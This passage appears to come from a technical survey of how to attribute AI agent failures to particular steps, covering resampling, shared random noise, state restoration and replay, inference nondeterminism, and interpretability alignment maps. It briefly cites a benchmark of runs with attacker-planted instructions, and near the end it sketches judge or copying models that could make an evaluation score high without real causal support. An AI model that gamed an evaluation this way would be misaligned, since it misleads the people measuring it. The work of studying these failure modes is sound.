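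## How can the effect of one step be separated from the randomness after it?

Suppose a shop's support agent greets a customer, looks up the order and then wrongly issues a refund, as it does in half of all such runs. To test whether the greeting caused the refund, an experimenter resamples the greeting and lets the agent continue. But the agent also makes every later decision again, so even if the greeting has no influence on the refund, about half of the reruns end without one and the greeting seems to have a large effect.

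Shah describes this problem in *Causal Agent Replay* and addresses it by adding a rule for choosing among the steps that seem to matter. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) proposes keeping the later randomness fixed instead.

### An inert step that scores like the decisive one

Mahale tests both approaches on an artificial chain of four steps whose true effects are known:

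a0, a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability

a3 = a1 if u3 < 0.9, otherwise 1 − a1

y = 0.5·a1 + 0.5·a3

Here a1 stands for a retrieval, and a3 for a tool call that usually acts on what the retrieval found. The outcome is y, and u3 is a random number between 0 and 1. Steps a0 and a2 affect nothing. In the recorded run, actions a0 to a3 were 0, 1, 1 and 1, and u3 was 0.77, so y was 1.

The marginal total effect of a step is the average outcome after redrawing that step and everything after it, minus the recorded outcome. Redrawing from either a0 or a1 onwards gives an average of 0.5, so each of these steps has an effect of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Redrawing only from a2 onwards leaves a1 at 1, and a3 is 1 in 90% of reruns. The average is then 0.95, and the effect of a2 is −0.05.

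The common-random-numbers total effect also redraws the chosen step, but every later step reuses its recorded noise, so it can change only if its inputs change. Redrawing a0 or a2 now leaves the outcome at 1. A redrawn a1 is 0 half the time, and a3 follows it because u3 is still 0.77, so the average outcome is 0.5.

| Step | Role | Marginal effect | Common-random-numbers effect | Direct part | Mediated part |
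|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| a2 | Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Mahale proves that a0 and a1 have equal marginal effects in every possible run of this chain, and so do a2 and a3. So no minimum effect size can separate the inert steps from the others.

Comparing neighbouring steps does separate them here. The average outcome is 0.5 if the experimenter redraws the steps starting at a0 or a1, 0.95 if the redrawing starts at a2 or a3, and 1 if nothing is redrawn. So keeping the recorded a1 raises the average by 0.45, keeping the recorded a3 raises it by 0.05, and keeping a0 or a2 adds nothing. This calculation needs no record of the noise, but it takes more runs to reach the same precision because it subtracts one noisy estimate from another.

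### When a zero hides an effect

In about one run in ten, u3 is 0.9 or more and the tool call does the opposite of what the retrieval suggests. The outcome is then 0.5 for either value of a1, so the decisive retrieval has a common-random-numbers effect of zero. Its marginal effect is also zero. But the retrieval still affects the outcome through two paths, which cancel. If the experimenter holds a3 at its recorded value and redraws a1, the average outcome changes by 0.25.

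The effect in these runs is exactly zero only if the two paths have equal weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its size is 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the other runs. Comparing neighbouring steps avoids the problem in this chain. If a1 was 1 and a3 was 0, the retrieval raised the expected outcome from 0.5 to 0.95, and the tool call lowered it back to 0.5.

The score for a single run, including this zero, also depends on an assumption about how the sampler uses its noise. In Mahale's equation, a high u3 makes a3 the opposite of a1, as with the contrary payer in the earlier example. A different equation could set a3 to 1 when u3 is below 0.9 if a1 is 1, and when u3 is below 0.1 if a1 is 0, without changing any probability. But in a run with a1 = 1 and u3 = 0.95, a3 would then be 0 whatever a1 is, and the effect of the retrieval would be −0.25 instead of zero. Gumbel-max sampling would give the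 same result.

A step can also score zero because it never varies. If the tool call always copies the retrieval, redrawing the call gives the same action every time, so the call scores zero on every measure even though it carries out the decision. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often redrawing changed the action. If it never did, the experiment hasn't tested the step.

### The last step that can still change the outcome

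Shah keeps the marginal effect and looks for the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step at which a new decision could still prevent the failure. In the refund example, redrawing the greeting, the lookup or the decision can prevent the refund, but redrawing the confirmation message can't. Shah tested the rule on a synthetic three-step model in which the middle step was decisive, and the rule identified that step.

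On the four-step chain, Mahale compared Shah's rule with picking the step that has the largest common-random-numbers effect. Shah's rule selected the tool call in all 60 simulated runs, while the other rule selected the retrieval in 52. The remaining eight are consistent with runs in which the tool call flips, because the retrieval then scores zero and the tool call scores 0.45.

Mahale doesn't count the 52 disagreements as errors, because Shah's rule is meant to find the step that settled the outcome, while Mahale's is meant to find the step whose own action made the most difference. A developer may need the tool call to block a harmful action just before it happens, or the retrieval to learn where the bad information came from.

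Shah's rule is also sensitive to the number of reruns. Redrawing a3 changes its action only 10% of the time, so 20 reruns have a 12% chance of showing no change. The rule would then move back to a2, which is inert but has the same marginal effect as a3, and could select a2 as the cause.

### Steps that fail only together

Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability 0.3, and both did in the recorded run.

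| Steps kept at their recorded actions | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Only the first | 0.30 |
| Only the second | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Redrawing one step while the other keeps its bad action lowers the probability of failure by 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.40, although redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91. If the other step is always redrawn, redrawing each step lowers it by 0.21. If we compare neighbouring steps, the first gets 0.21 and the second gets 0.70. These add up to 0.91, but the second step gets more blame only because it came later.

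The Shapley value, applied earlier to retrieved passages, averages over both orders and gives each step (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. In a synthetic test of this kind, Shah's tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The estimates added up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. The test confirms that the estimator works on a small model with a known answer, but doesn't show whether it works on a real agent.

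As with retrieved passages, trying every subset soon becomes impractical, so Shah samples random orders of the steps and pairs each with its reverse. The method can create unlikely histories. For example, if the agent's last message keeps its recorded wording while all earlier steps are redrawn, the message may confirm a refund that the agent never issued in the new history.

When the same subset comes up again, Shah's tool reruns the agent, because reusing the stored estimate would make the error bars misleadingly narrow. *llmSHAP* (2025), which studies the influence of parts of a prompt, favours storing model outputs when exact guarantees matter. Stored outputs guarantee that the Shapley values add up to the total effect, whereas repeated sampling only reduces the noise. An experimenter could keep this guarantee without understating the uncertainty by storing each subset's estimate and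 calculating its uncertainty from the runs used to produce it.

### Replacing a step with a better one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a correction instead of redrawing it. For each step in a failed run, a language model writes up to three corrected versions. The step scores 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Unlike redrawing, this method can test a step where the agent would always make the same mistake.

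The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks of mathematics, programming and web research. For the two web benchmarks, a language model predicted the outcome of each repair instead of rerunning the agent. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each web benchmark by hand and judged 90.9% and 86.2% of them correct.

The model that wrote the corrections was also given the correct answer and told not to use it directly. Removing that answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a web-search benchmark on which the main experiment had repaired 21.9% of failures. Some of the corrections may therefore have supplied information that the agent couldn't have found at that step.

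A score of 1 shows that someone could have repaired the run at that step, which is weaker than showing that the step caused the failure, because a later step may be able to correct an earlier step's mistake. Randomness can also produce a false positive if the later steps are sampled again. If 20% of fresh continuations succeed anyway, a step that has no effect on the outcome still has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of scoring 1 when it is tested with three replacements. Shah's comparison of whole outcome distributions is less vulnerable to a single lucky run.

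### Direct and mediated effects

Mahale also applies mediation analysis to single steps. Mahale measures the direct effect of the retrieval by redrawing the retrieval while holding every later action at its recorded value. In the four-step chain, a3 stays at 1, so the average outcome is 0.75 and the direct effect is −0.25. The mediated effect is the remaining −0.25 of the common-random-numbers effect.

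Pinning can force the agent into actions it would rarely take. If the new a1 is 1, the chain would choose the pinned a3 = 1 in 90% of cases, but if the new a1 is 0, in only 10%. The average stays at 50% however closely the tool call follows the retrieval, so Mahale reports the two cases separately. The case where the action changed matters more, because the direct effect comes entirely from it. In that case, the support agent might be forced to issue a refund after the lookup showed that the shop had already paid one.

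Direct and mediated effects can also have opposite signs. A retrieved document may support approving a loan but also prompt a later check that raises a warning. In Mahale's example, which uses the same recorded actions and the outcome y = 0.2·a1 − 0.8·a3, the total effect of redrawing the retrieval is +0.30, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40. The "mediated share" would be 0.40/0.30, or 133%. Mahale recommends leaving the share undefined in such cases and reporting the number of them.

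*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of an action that passes through later agents' actions from the effect that passes through the environment. In a simulated sepsis case, a clinician accepted an AI system's recommendation and the treatment failed. The researchers estimated that overriding the recommendation at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of leading to success. They attributed 45.6% of this effect to later decisions by the clinician and the AI system, and 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition.

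These percentages depend on how the method divides the effect of interactions. Suppose a patient recovers only if an early treatment improves their condition and the doctors also respond to the improvement. Changing only the doctors' later actions or only the patient's condition has no effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues measure the agents' part first and assign the remainder to the environment, so their formula attributes the whole effect to the patient's condition. Measuring the environment's part first would attribute it all to the doctors.

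### Keeping the randomness shared when the texts differ

Common random numbers require each decision to receive the same noise in both runs. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows that reusing a seed can fail to ensure this, even if the change being tested has no effect. In one example, a simulated epidemic includes a placebo vaccine that never prevents an infection. The program still draws an extra random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. Every later event then receives a different number from the one it received in the run without the vaccine, so the epidemic can take a different course.

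Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "person 12 meets person 30 on day 5". Events that happen in only one run have no counterpart in the other. For agents, the choice is again whether to tie the noise to the step number or to the decision. Mahale uses the step number. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, ties a tool's random faults to the tool, the record it accesses and the number of times the agent has made that request, so an unrelated extra call doesn't change the other faults.

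Even with matched noise, two runs can produce different tokens if the model's probabilities differ between them. Maximal coupling gives the two runs the highest possible chance of producing the same token. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) describe it in two steps in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*. If the recorded token had probability p and now has probability q, the second run keeps it with probability q/p, or always if q is larger than p. If the second run doesn't keep the token, it draws a new one from those whose probability rose, in proportion to the rise. The two tokens agree with probability 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions.

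Maximal coupling needs both distributions at the time of the draw, but shared Gumbel noise doesn't. Daliri and colleagues prove that two draws with shared Gumbel noise still agree with probability at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions. The simplest method, which uses one shared random number and a fixed vocabulary order, does much worse.

| Method | Needs both distributions | Agreement at a distance of 0.18 |
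|---|---|---|
| Maximal coupling | Yes | 82% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | No | At least 69% |
| One shared number, fixed vocabulary order | No | 0.4% to 63% in Mahale's tests |

Mahale's tests used artificial distributions over 32 to 100,000 tokens rather than a language model. Daliri and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of two Gemma models and found that Gumbel noise often came close to the maximum. The very low figures in the last row are therefore a reason to avoid that sampler, but not to give up on shared noise.

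Small differences still add up over a long text. If the distance is 0.01 at every token for as long as the texts agree, maximal coupling has a 95% chance of producing the same five-token command in both runs, but only a 0.7% chance of producing the same 500-token message. After the first different token, the model reads different texts in the two runs, and its probabilities usually move further apart.

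This also limits how well the result for Mahale's inert steps carries over to real agents. In the chain, a0 has no path to the outcome, but in most agents a new greeting stays in the text the model reads at every later step and may slightly change its probabilities. Shared noise will often keep the later actions the same, but it can't guarantee an effect of exactly zero.

### How many runs shared noise saves

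Suppose one version of an agent succeeds in 60% of runs and another in 70%. If the runs are independent, the difference between a pair of results, one from each version, has a variance of 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. If the runs in each pair share noise and the better version succeeds whenever the other does, the results differ in only 10% of pairs and the variance is 0.09. The experimenter then needs a fifth as many pairs for the same precision.

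*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured such savings by giving different models the same Gumbel noise. On computer science questions, comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples to reach the same error. The saving reached 75% for very similar models and was almost zero for very different ones. The method needs access to the next-token probabilities, and the models must share a vocabulary.

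Sharing noise doesn't change the expected difference between two models' average scores, but it can change how often one beats the other. If two models give the preferred answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the better one wins 30% of comparisons with independent noise and loses 20%. With shared noise, it wins 10% and never loses. In one test by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, Llama 8B and a compressed version of it tied for first place with independent noise, but the original ranked higher with shared noise. Anyone reporting such win rates therefore has to state how the samples were paired.

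In Sakib's experiment, a 2-billion-parameter language model used tools to handle office tasks in a simulator where tool calls failed at random. At the start of training, the pattern of faults accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in rewards. Giving all attempts at a task the same faults removed this variance from comparisons between them. The final success rate was 66.8% when attempts shared faults during training and 61.8% when they did not. But each condition had only three training runs, and the improvement over the course of training missed the criterion Sakib had set in advance.

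Shared noise may still leave too much variation to rank individual actions. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) replayed saved moments of a simulated fire with eight firefighting agents, which were not language models. Each agent had 20 possible actions, and all 20 were tested under the same random events. Even 256 replays per action, or 5,120 for one agent at one moment, were too few to rank the actions reliably. Four trained models predicted the team's results well but overestimated the effects of single actions by a factor of 9 to 42.

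## Can a run be restored exactly enough to intervene on it?

To change step 12 of an agent's run and see what follows, an experimenter has to restore the system to its state just before that step. If a file, a database entry or a random number then differs from the original run, the result mixes the effect of that difference with the effect of the change.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should run this kind of experiment. They use ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, some of which contain harmful instructions planted by an attacker, to show how finished records can mislead. In 84.9% of successful attacks, the instruction had come from an online service rather than a local source such as a file. But services also carried the instruction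 in 84.6% of the tasks, so the first figure mostly reflects how the designers built the test. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio between the two sources was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), which is no evidence that either is more dangerous.

### What has to be restored

Pakhomov and Nijkamp use "executable state" to mean the environment together with the running processes. They keep the text the agent reads separate from this state, because that text is what the experimenter wants to edit.

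| Part of the system | What can happen if the restoration misses it |
|---|---|
| Context | The agent decides from different text |
| Files and databases | A command reads data from later in the run |
| Running programs and tools | Their memory no longer matches the files |
| Random streams | Simulated faults occur at different tool calls |
| Model server | The same prompt produces different text |

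The restored parts of a run have to come from the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that if only the files are restored, a running program still holds the contents of files that no longer exist, and if only the program is restored, it works on files from a later moment. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, describe an agent that corrects a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the corrections in place.

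Such mistakes don't always cause an error. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, the program kept using the databases it already had in memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original.

### Why models vary at temperature 0

The same prompt can produce different text at temperature 0, even though the model always picks its most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports 80 different answers when Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

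The differences start with rounding. A computer stores these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the sum. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it rounds up to 1,240.

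The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU, the chip that does the calculations, divides the work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a GPU with two processors has to add four numbers for each request. For a single request, one processor computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the GPU combines the results. For four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right. The final digits of the sums can differ, which can change the token the model picks if two are almost equally likely.

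This calculation is deterministic, so the same batch always gives the same result. But other users' traffic affects the output, and an experimenter can't record or control that traffic, so it counts as noise in a causal model of the agent.

Agents make many model calls, so small differences have many chances to grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs of a coding agent using DeepSWE-preview first diverged at a median of token 5 at the default temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. But different text doesn't always lead to different actions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted the distinct action sequences in five runs per question at temperature 0. The average was 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5 and 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B.

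Restoring a run can change the calculation. During the original run, the server may keep the KV cache from when the model wrote its earlier steps. After a restoration, it may have to rebuild the cache by reading the recorded text all at once. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference changes the calculation in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, with their deterministic modes switched on. They let a model write a response, had a separate copy of the program read the same text, and compared the next-token scores at each position.

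With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups matched at all 384 positions, but the fourth matched at only three. With Gemma 3 4B, the best set-up matched at 192 positions and the others at five or fewer. A match required every bit of every score to be identical, so many of these mismatches would not have changed the chosen token. Vosti, the researchers' own server, matched in all 5,488 comparisons, which covered seven models and included other kinds of comparison.

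### Copies that agree with each other but not with the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also measured how closely restored runs match the original when only the tools are random. A fixed program, rather than a language model, took the correct actions in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for testing agents. Tool calls failed at random with a probability of 5% or 20%, and the program retried any that failed.

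They saved 24 states partway through these runs and restored each one five times. The saved data were identical in every copy, and each new process started from the same random seed as the original run. The five copies agreed in all 24 cases, but their continuations differed from the live run's in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The saved data did not include the position in the stream of random numbers. Suppose a seed produces the numbers 0.62, 0.03, 0.71, 0.48 and 0.01, and a tool call fails if its number is below 0.05. If the live run has used the first two numbers when the experimenter saves the state, its next three calls use 0.71, 0.48 and 0.01, and the third one fails. A restored copy starts again from 0.62, so its second call fails instead of its third. Every copy restarts from the same wrong position, so comparing copies can't reveal the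 error.

Saving and restoring the position of the stream removed all the differences.

| Continuation compared with the live run | Differences at 5% tool failures | Differences at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the start, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Saved state restored, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Saved state and stream position restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

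The failures in the third row matched the live run about as poorly as unrelated random draws, which would differ in roughly 45% and 84% of cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp first used one seed for all the states, which gave 18 and 24 differences but only four distinct patterns of failures in the live runs. They then repeated the test with a separate seed for each state, and chose the second version as their main result after seeing both.

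They had checked the copies with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the saved data. In a separate test, this check detected all 45 deliberate changes. But a hash covers only the saved data, so it can't show whether anything was left out.

The final scores never changed, because the program kept retrying until its calls succeeded. An experimenter who compared only scores would have missed the problem. A language model might change its plan after an unexpected failure, which could affect the score, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't measured this. They also designed their set of 24 states rather than sampling them at random, so the rates don't apply to other agents.

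They propose that researchers publish a replay certificate with any such experiment. To obtain one, the experimenter restores a state, continues the run without editing it, and measures how often the result agrees with a reference. The reference can be the live run or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps, but not another restored copy. The experimenter sets the required level of agreement in advance and also plants known differences to confirm that the check can find them. Even a perfect certificate applies only to the actions tested, since a different agent might use a part of the state that the snapshot lacks.

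### Exact replay and equal distributions

How closely a restored run must match the original depends on the causal question. Suppose a tool failed at step 14, the agent gave up, and a developer asks whether this run would have succeeded if the agent had read a clearer message at step 12. Because this counterfactual is about one particular run, the tool must fail in the same circumstances as before. The developer therefore needs exact replay, in which an unedited continuation reproduces the original one completely. The estimators that reuse recorded noise also need exact replay.

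If the developer instead asks how often the agent would succeed with the clearer message, the tool may fail at different times in each continuation, as long as it fails as often and in the same circumstances as in the original system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this distributional equality. The developer needs many continuations with independent random numbers. Five copies with the same seed and a deterministic agent would be identical, so they would provide only one sample.

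Exact replay is harder to achieve than distributional equality but easier to check, because a single mismatch disproves it. Checking distributional equality requires estimating the difference between two success rates. If both are near 50%, measuring that difference to within 5 percentage points takes about 770 runs for each rate. The original run provides only one continuation to compare against, so the other reference runs have to start from states rebuilt in some other way.

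A comparison can still be valid when the restoration is imperfect. If the edited and unedited continuations both start from the same restored copy, the difference between them is the effect of the edit in that copy. But the edit might have had a different effect in the original run. Mahale recommends measuring how much unedited replays differ from the recorded run, and not reporting any effect smaller than that.

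### An edited history in an unedited world

Even if the environment is restored perfectly, editing the agent's history can create a state that the system would never reach in an ordinary run. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong file at step 4. The experimenter restores the run at step 10 and removes the deletion from the history, but the file is still missing. If the agent then looks for the file, nothing in its history explains why it is gone, so the agent's reaction is an artifact of the experiment.

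Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the result as a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of what the agent reads with the environment held fixed. To measure the total effect of the deletion, the experimenter must either start before step 4 or repair both the history and the disk.

The damage to the environment alone can greatly reduce an agent's performance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they received a correct version of the program before each one, and 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes. An experiment that corrected only the agent's history would leave those changes in place.

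Tools that help agents recover from errors have the opposite mismatch. Guo and colleagues' system restores an earlier environment but deliberately leaves the agent's memory of the failed attempt in the context, so that the agent can avoid the same mistake. An experimenter who wants to return to the original step 10 has to restore the old context as well.

### How existing methods return to a step

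Methods that intervene partway through a run return to the chosen step by repeating the recorded steps, resuming the recorded conversation, or loading a checkpoint of the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared several of these methods. Min and colleagues tested what happens when an agent continues from a summary of its history. Who&When Pro is a set of 12,326 labelled failures, each with one planted error. REFLECT inserts a repair message into a failed run. The table also includes Shah's replay tool and DeltaBox.

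| Method | How it returns to the step | Reported check of the restored state |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Repeats the recorded commands | A hash of the commands, but not of the state they produced |
| Who&When Pro | Repeats the recorded steps with stored tool results | Stops if a step causes an error |
| REFLECT | Resumes the recorded conversation | None |
| Shah | Keeps the recorded actions fixed | Recommends reporting how often actions match, but gives no figure |
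| Dong and colleagues | Loads saved files and process memory | 61 tests of the file system |

None of these papers reports how often an unedited continuation matches the original run. Repeating the steps has the advantage of also repeating the random draws, if the process starts from the same seed. The repeated run matched the live run in all 24 of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's cases. But the same commands can still lead to different states, and a hash of the commands would not reveal the difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches in small tests of AppWorld. Min and colleagues also used AppWorld, but nobody has checked the 590 states in their study.

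Restoring the conversation is enough for an agent that only converses. A coding agent also changes files, which stay as they were at the end of the run unless the experimenter restores them too.

In Dong and colleagues' tests with coding agents, returning to an earlier step took 14.2 seconds on average by restarting the agent and repeating its actions, and 1.86 milliseconds by restoring a checkpoint with DeltaBox. DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what changes between steps, which is about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running process that it can clone. A copy of a process's memory should include the position of any random number stream inside that process, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots omitted. The copy doesn't include the language model, because that runs on a separate server.

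### Actions that nobody can undo

Loading a checkpoint can't undo a sent email or a payment. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, gets the school's approval and authorizes a payment to one supplier. Then it returns to the saved state to consider a second supplier. If the software uses only the restored state, it may ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

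Zheng and colleagues solve this with a record of past authorizations that the agent can't edit and a restoration doesn't erase. A checking program uses the record to find every safe way to continue, or proves that there is none. If the restored agent asks for approval again, the software reuses the earlier approval. This protects the school, but the restored run can't show whether the school would have approved a different request, because nobody asks the school a second time.

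Guo and colleagues undo changes to remote services with compensating actions. Their software saves database rows before an agent changes or deletes them, and records which rows the agent adds. To go back, it restores the saved rows and deletes the added ones, starting with the latest change. The prototype handles only databases and relies on nobody else changing the same data in the meantime. An experimenter who needs 50 continuations on the same database therefore has to run them one after another.

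The software also refuses any call that it can't undo. An agent may act differently after a refusal than after a successful call, so the experiment no longer tests the system that people use. The practical alternative for emails and payments is a simulated tool, but the results then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

### Hosted models and the price of determinism

Many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers, where the experimenter can't control the batch size or save the random stream. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such model at temperature 1. They could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The sample from the hosted model is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

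Settings on hosted models can also have unexpected effects. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports that Gemini 3 Pro at first gave the same action sequence in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7. The responses varied normally only after the researchers changed a second sampling setting. Without that change, the model would have seemed far more consistent than it was.

An experimenter can still reuse a hosted model's recorded outputs up to the step where they intervene. After that, the model has to generate new text, and the experimenter can't reproduce the randomness of the original run. Experiments on hosted models can therefore usually estimate how often an outcome would occur, but not what one particular run would have produced.

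With an open model, the experimenter can make outputs deterministic, but the model runs more slowly. When Thinking Machines Lab made the GPU add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 responses rose from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of 11 needed determinism, the whole batch's speed fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured speed losses of up to 74% with vLLM's deterministic mode.

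The paper's own method keeps the faster calculations but always runs them at the same batch size. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to 256 entries with dummies. This was 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's deterministic mode. The outputs matched for all 32 test prompts on each of three large models, though the test generated at most eight tokens per prompt.

The guarantee holds only for the same hardware and software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different GPU generations can add the same numbers in different orders and round intermediate results differently. A team that wants an exact replay of a run a year later therefore has to keep the same type of GPU and software versions as well as the saved state.

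## What does a well-fitting high-level model of a whole system prove?

Even if an experimenter can restore every run exactly and the high-level model predicts every outcome, the fit may come more from the alignment map than from the system. A complicated enough map can itself carry out the algorithm that the experimenter hopes to find in the system.

### Maps that do the computing

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation in distributed alignment search with any invertible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates. It proves that if the experimenter may use any such map, then for almost any neural network that solves a task, every algorithm that solves the task passes the interchange test.

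The theorem covers deterministic models without loops and has five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. In every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and for each possible output there must be activations that would produce it. The network needs enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own group. Finally, the network must already solve the task.

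The theorem holds because of the conditions on the layers. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as extreme overfitting because it requires complete knowledge of the network.

Their experiments show that maps of this kind can also be learned. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, Juana. The high-level model has one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights. Learned maps also aligned the high-level model with trained language models too small to have learned the task, though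 less accurately.

### When a language model assigns the meanings

In a pipeline, the map is often a language model that reads text and labels it. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read records of agents' runs and mark, for example, whether each agent had kept track of the state of its task. On airline customer-service tasks, GPT-5 flagged inconsistent tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations don't show what caused a particular run to fail.

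The theorem doesn't apply directly to pipelines that sample their text, but a capable judge can create the same problem. Suppose the checker writes only "Invoice 4417 received", without comparing anything. The payer looks up the order for whichever invoice the message names, and pays if the amounts match. A judge with access to the same orders labels the message "approved" because invoice 4417 is correct. If the experimenter swaps this message into a run on the incorrect invoice 4418, the payer looks up 4417 and pays. The high-level model predicted a payment, so the swap counts as a success. The score can reach 100% even though the checker never approved anything.

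The trick works because the message identifies the invoice. If the checker could write only "APPROVED" or "REJECTED", the judge could not identify the invoice from the message and so could not supply its own verdict.

### Restricting the map and testing it on new cases

One reply is to allow only simple maps. As the language model learned the mango task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step, while the most complex maps scored almost perfectly throughout training. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because success with a non-linear map is weaker evidence.

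But linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a deliberately absurd algorithm that uses a singular verb after "man" and a plural verb after "woman". Suppose a layer stores two values, gender and grammatical number, as (−3, −1) for "man" and (3, −1) for "woman". Nothing later in the model uses the gender value, and the model writes "are" if the grammatical number value is above zero. If the experimenter replaces only the part of the "man" state that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the same part of the "woman" state, the result is (0, 2), and the model writes "are". The swap has used the difference in gender to change the grammatical number, although the model itself never connects the two.

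The researchers found such connections in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. One seemed to locate the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B's two-digit additions. A swap could change the model's answer for 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as if nothing had been carried. Yet deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for deletions, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to add.

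The counterpart in a pipeline would be a language model trained to copy one feature from one message to another and rewarded when the payer reacts as predicted. If asked to copy the supplier's country, the model could learn to add the word "urgent" whenever the other invoice is foreign.

A second reply is to fix the map before testing it on new cases. In the mango task, the learned maps failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. For the invoices, the experimenter could give the judge a written definition of "approved" and show it only the message, without the orders or the payment. The experimenter could then use new suppliers, amounts and wordings to test whether the labels still predict what the payer does.

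It also helps to repeat the procedure on a system that can't do what the high-level model describes, as Sutter and colleagues did with untrained networks. Here, that could be a pipeline whose checker never sees the invoice. If the score stays high, the verdict must come from the judge or another component.

### Agreement on the interventions tried

Even a good map does not establish what happens under untried interventions. Suppose two reviewers each send the payer a verdict. In one high-level model, the payer pays if both approve, and in another, it pays if the verdicts agree.

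| First reviewer | Second reviewer | Prediction of "both approve" | Prediction of "verdicts agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Pays | Pays |
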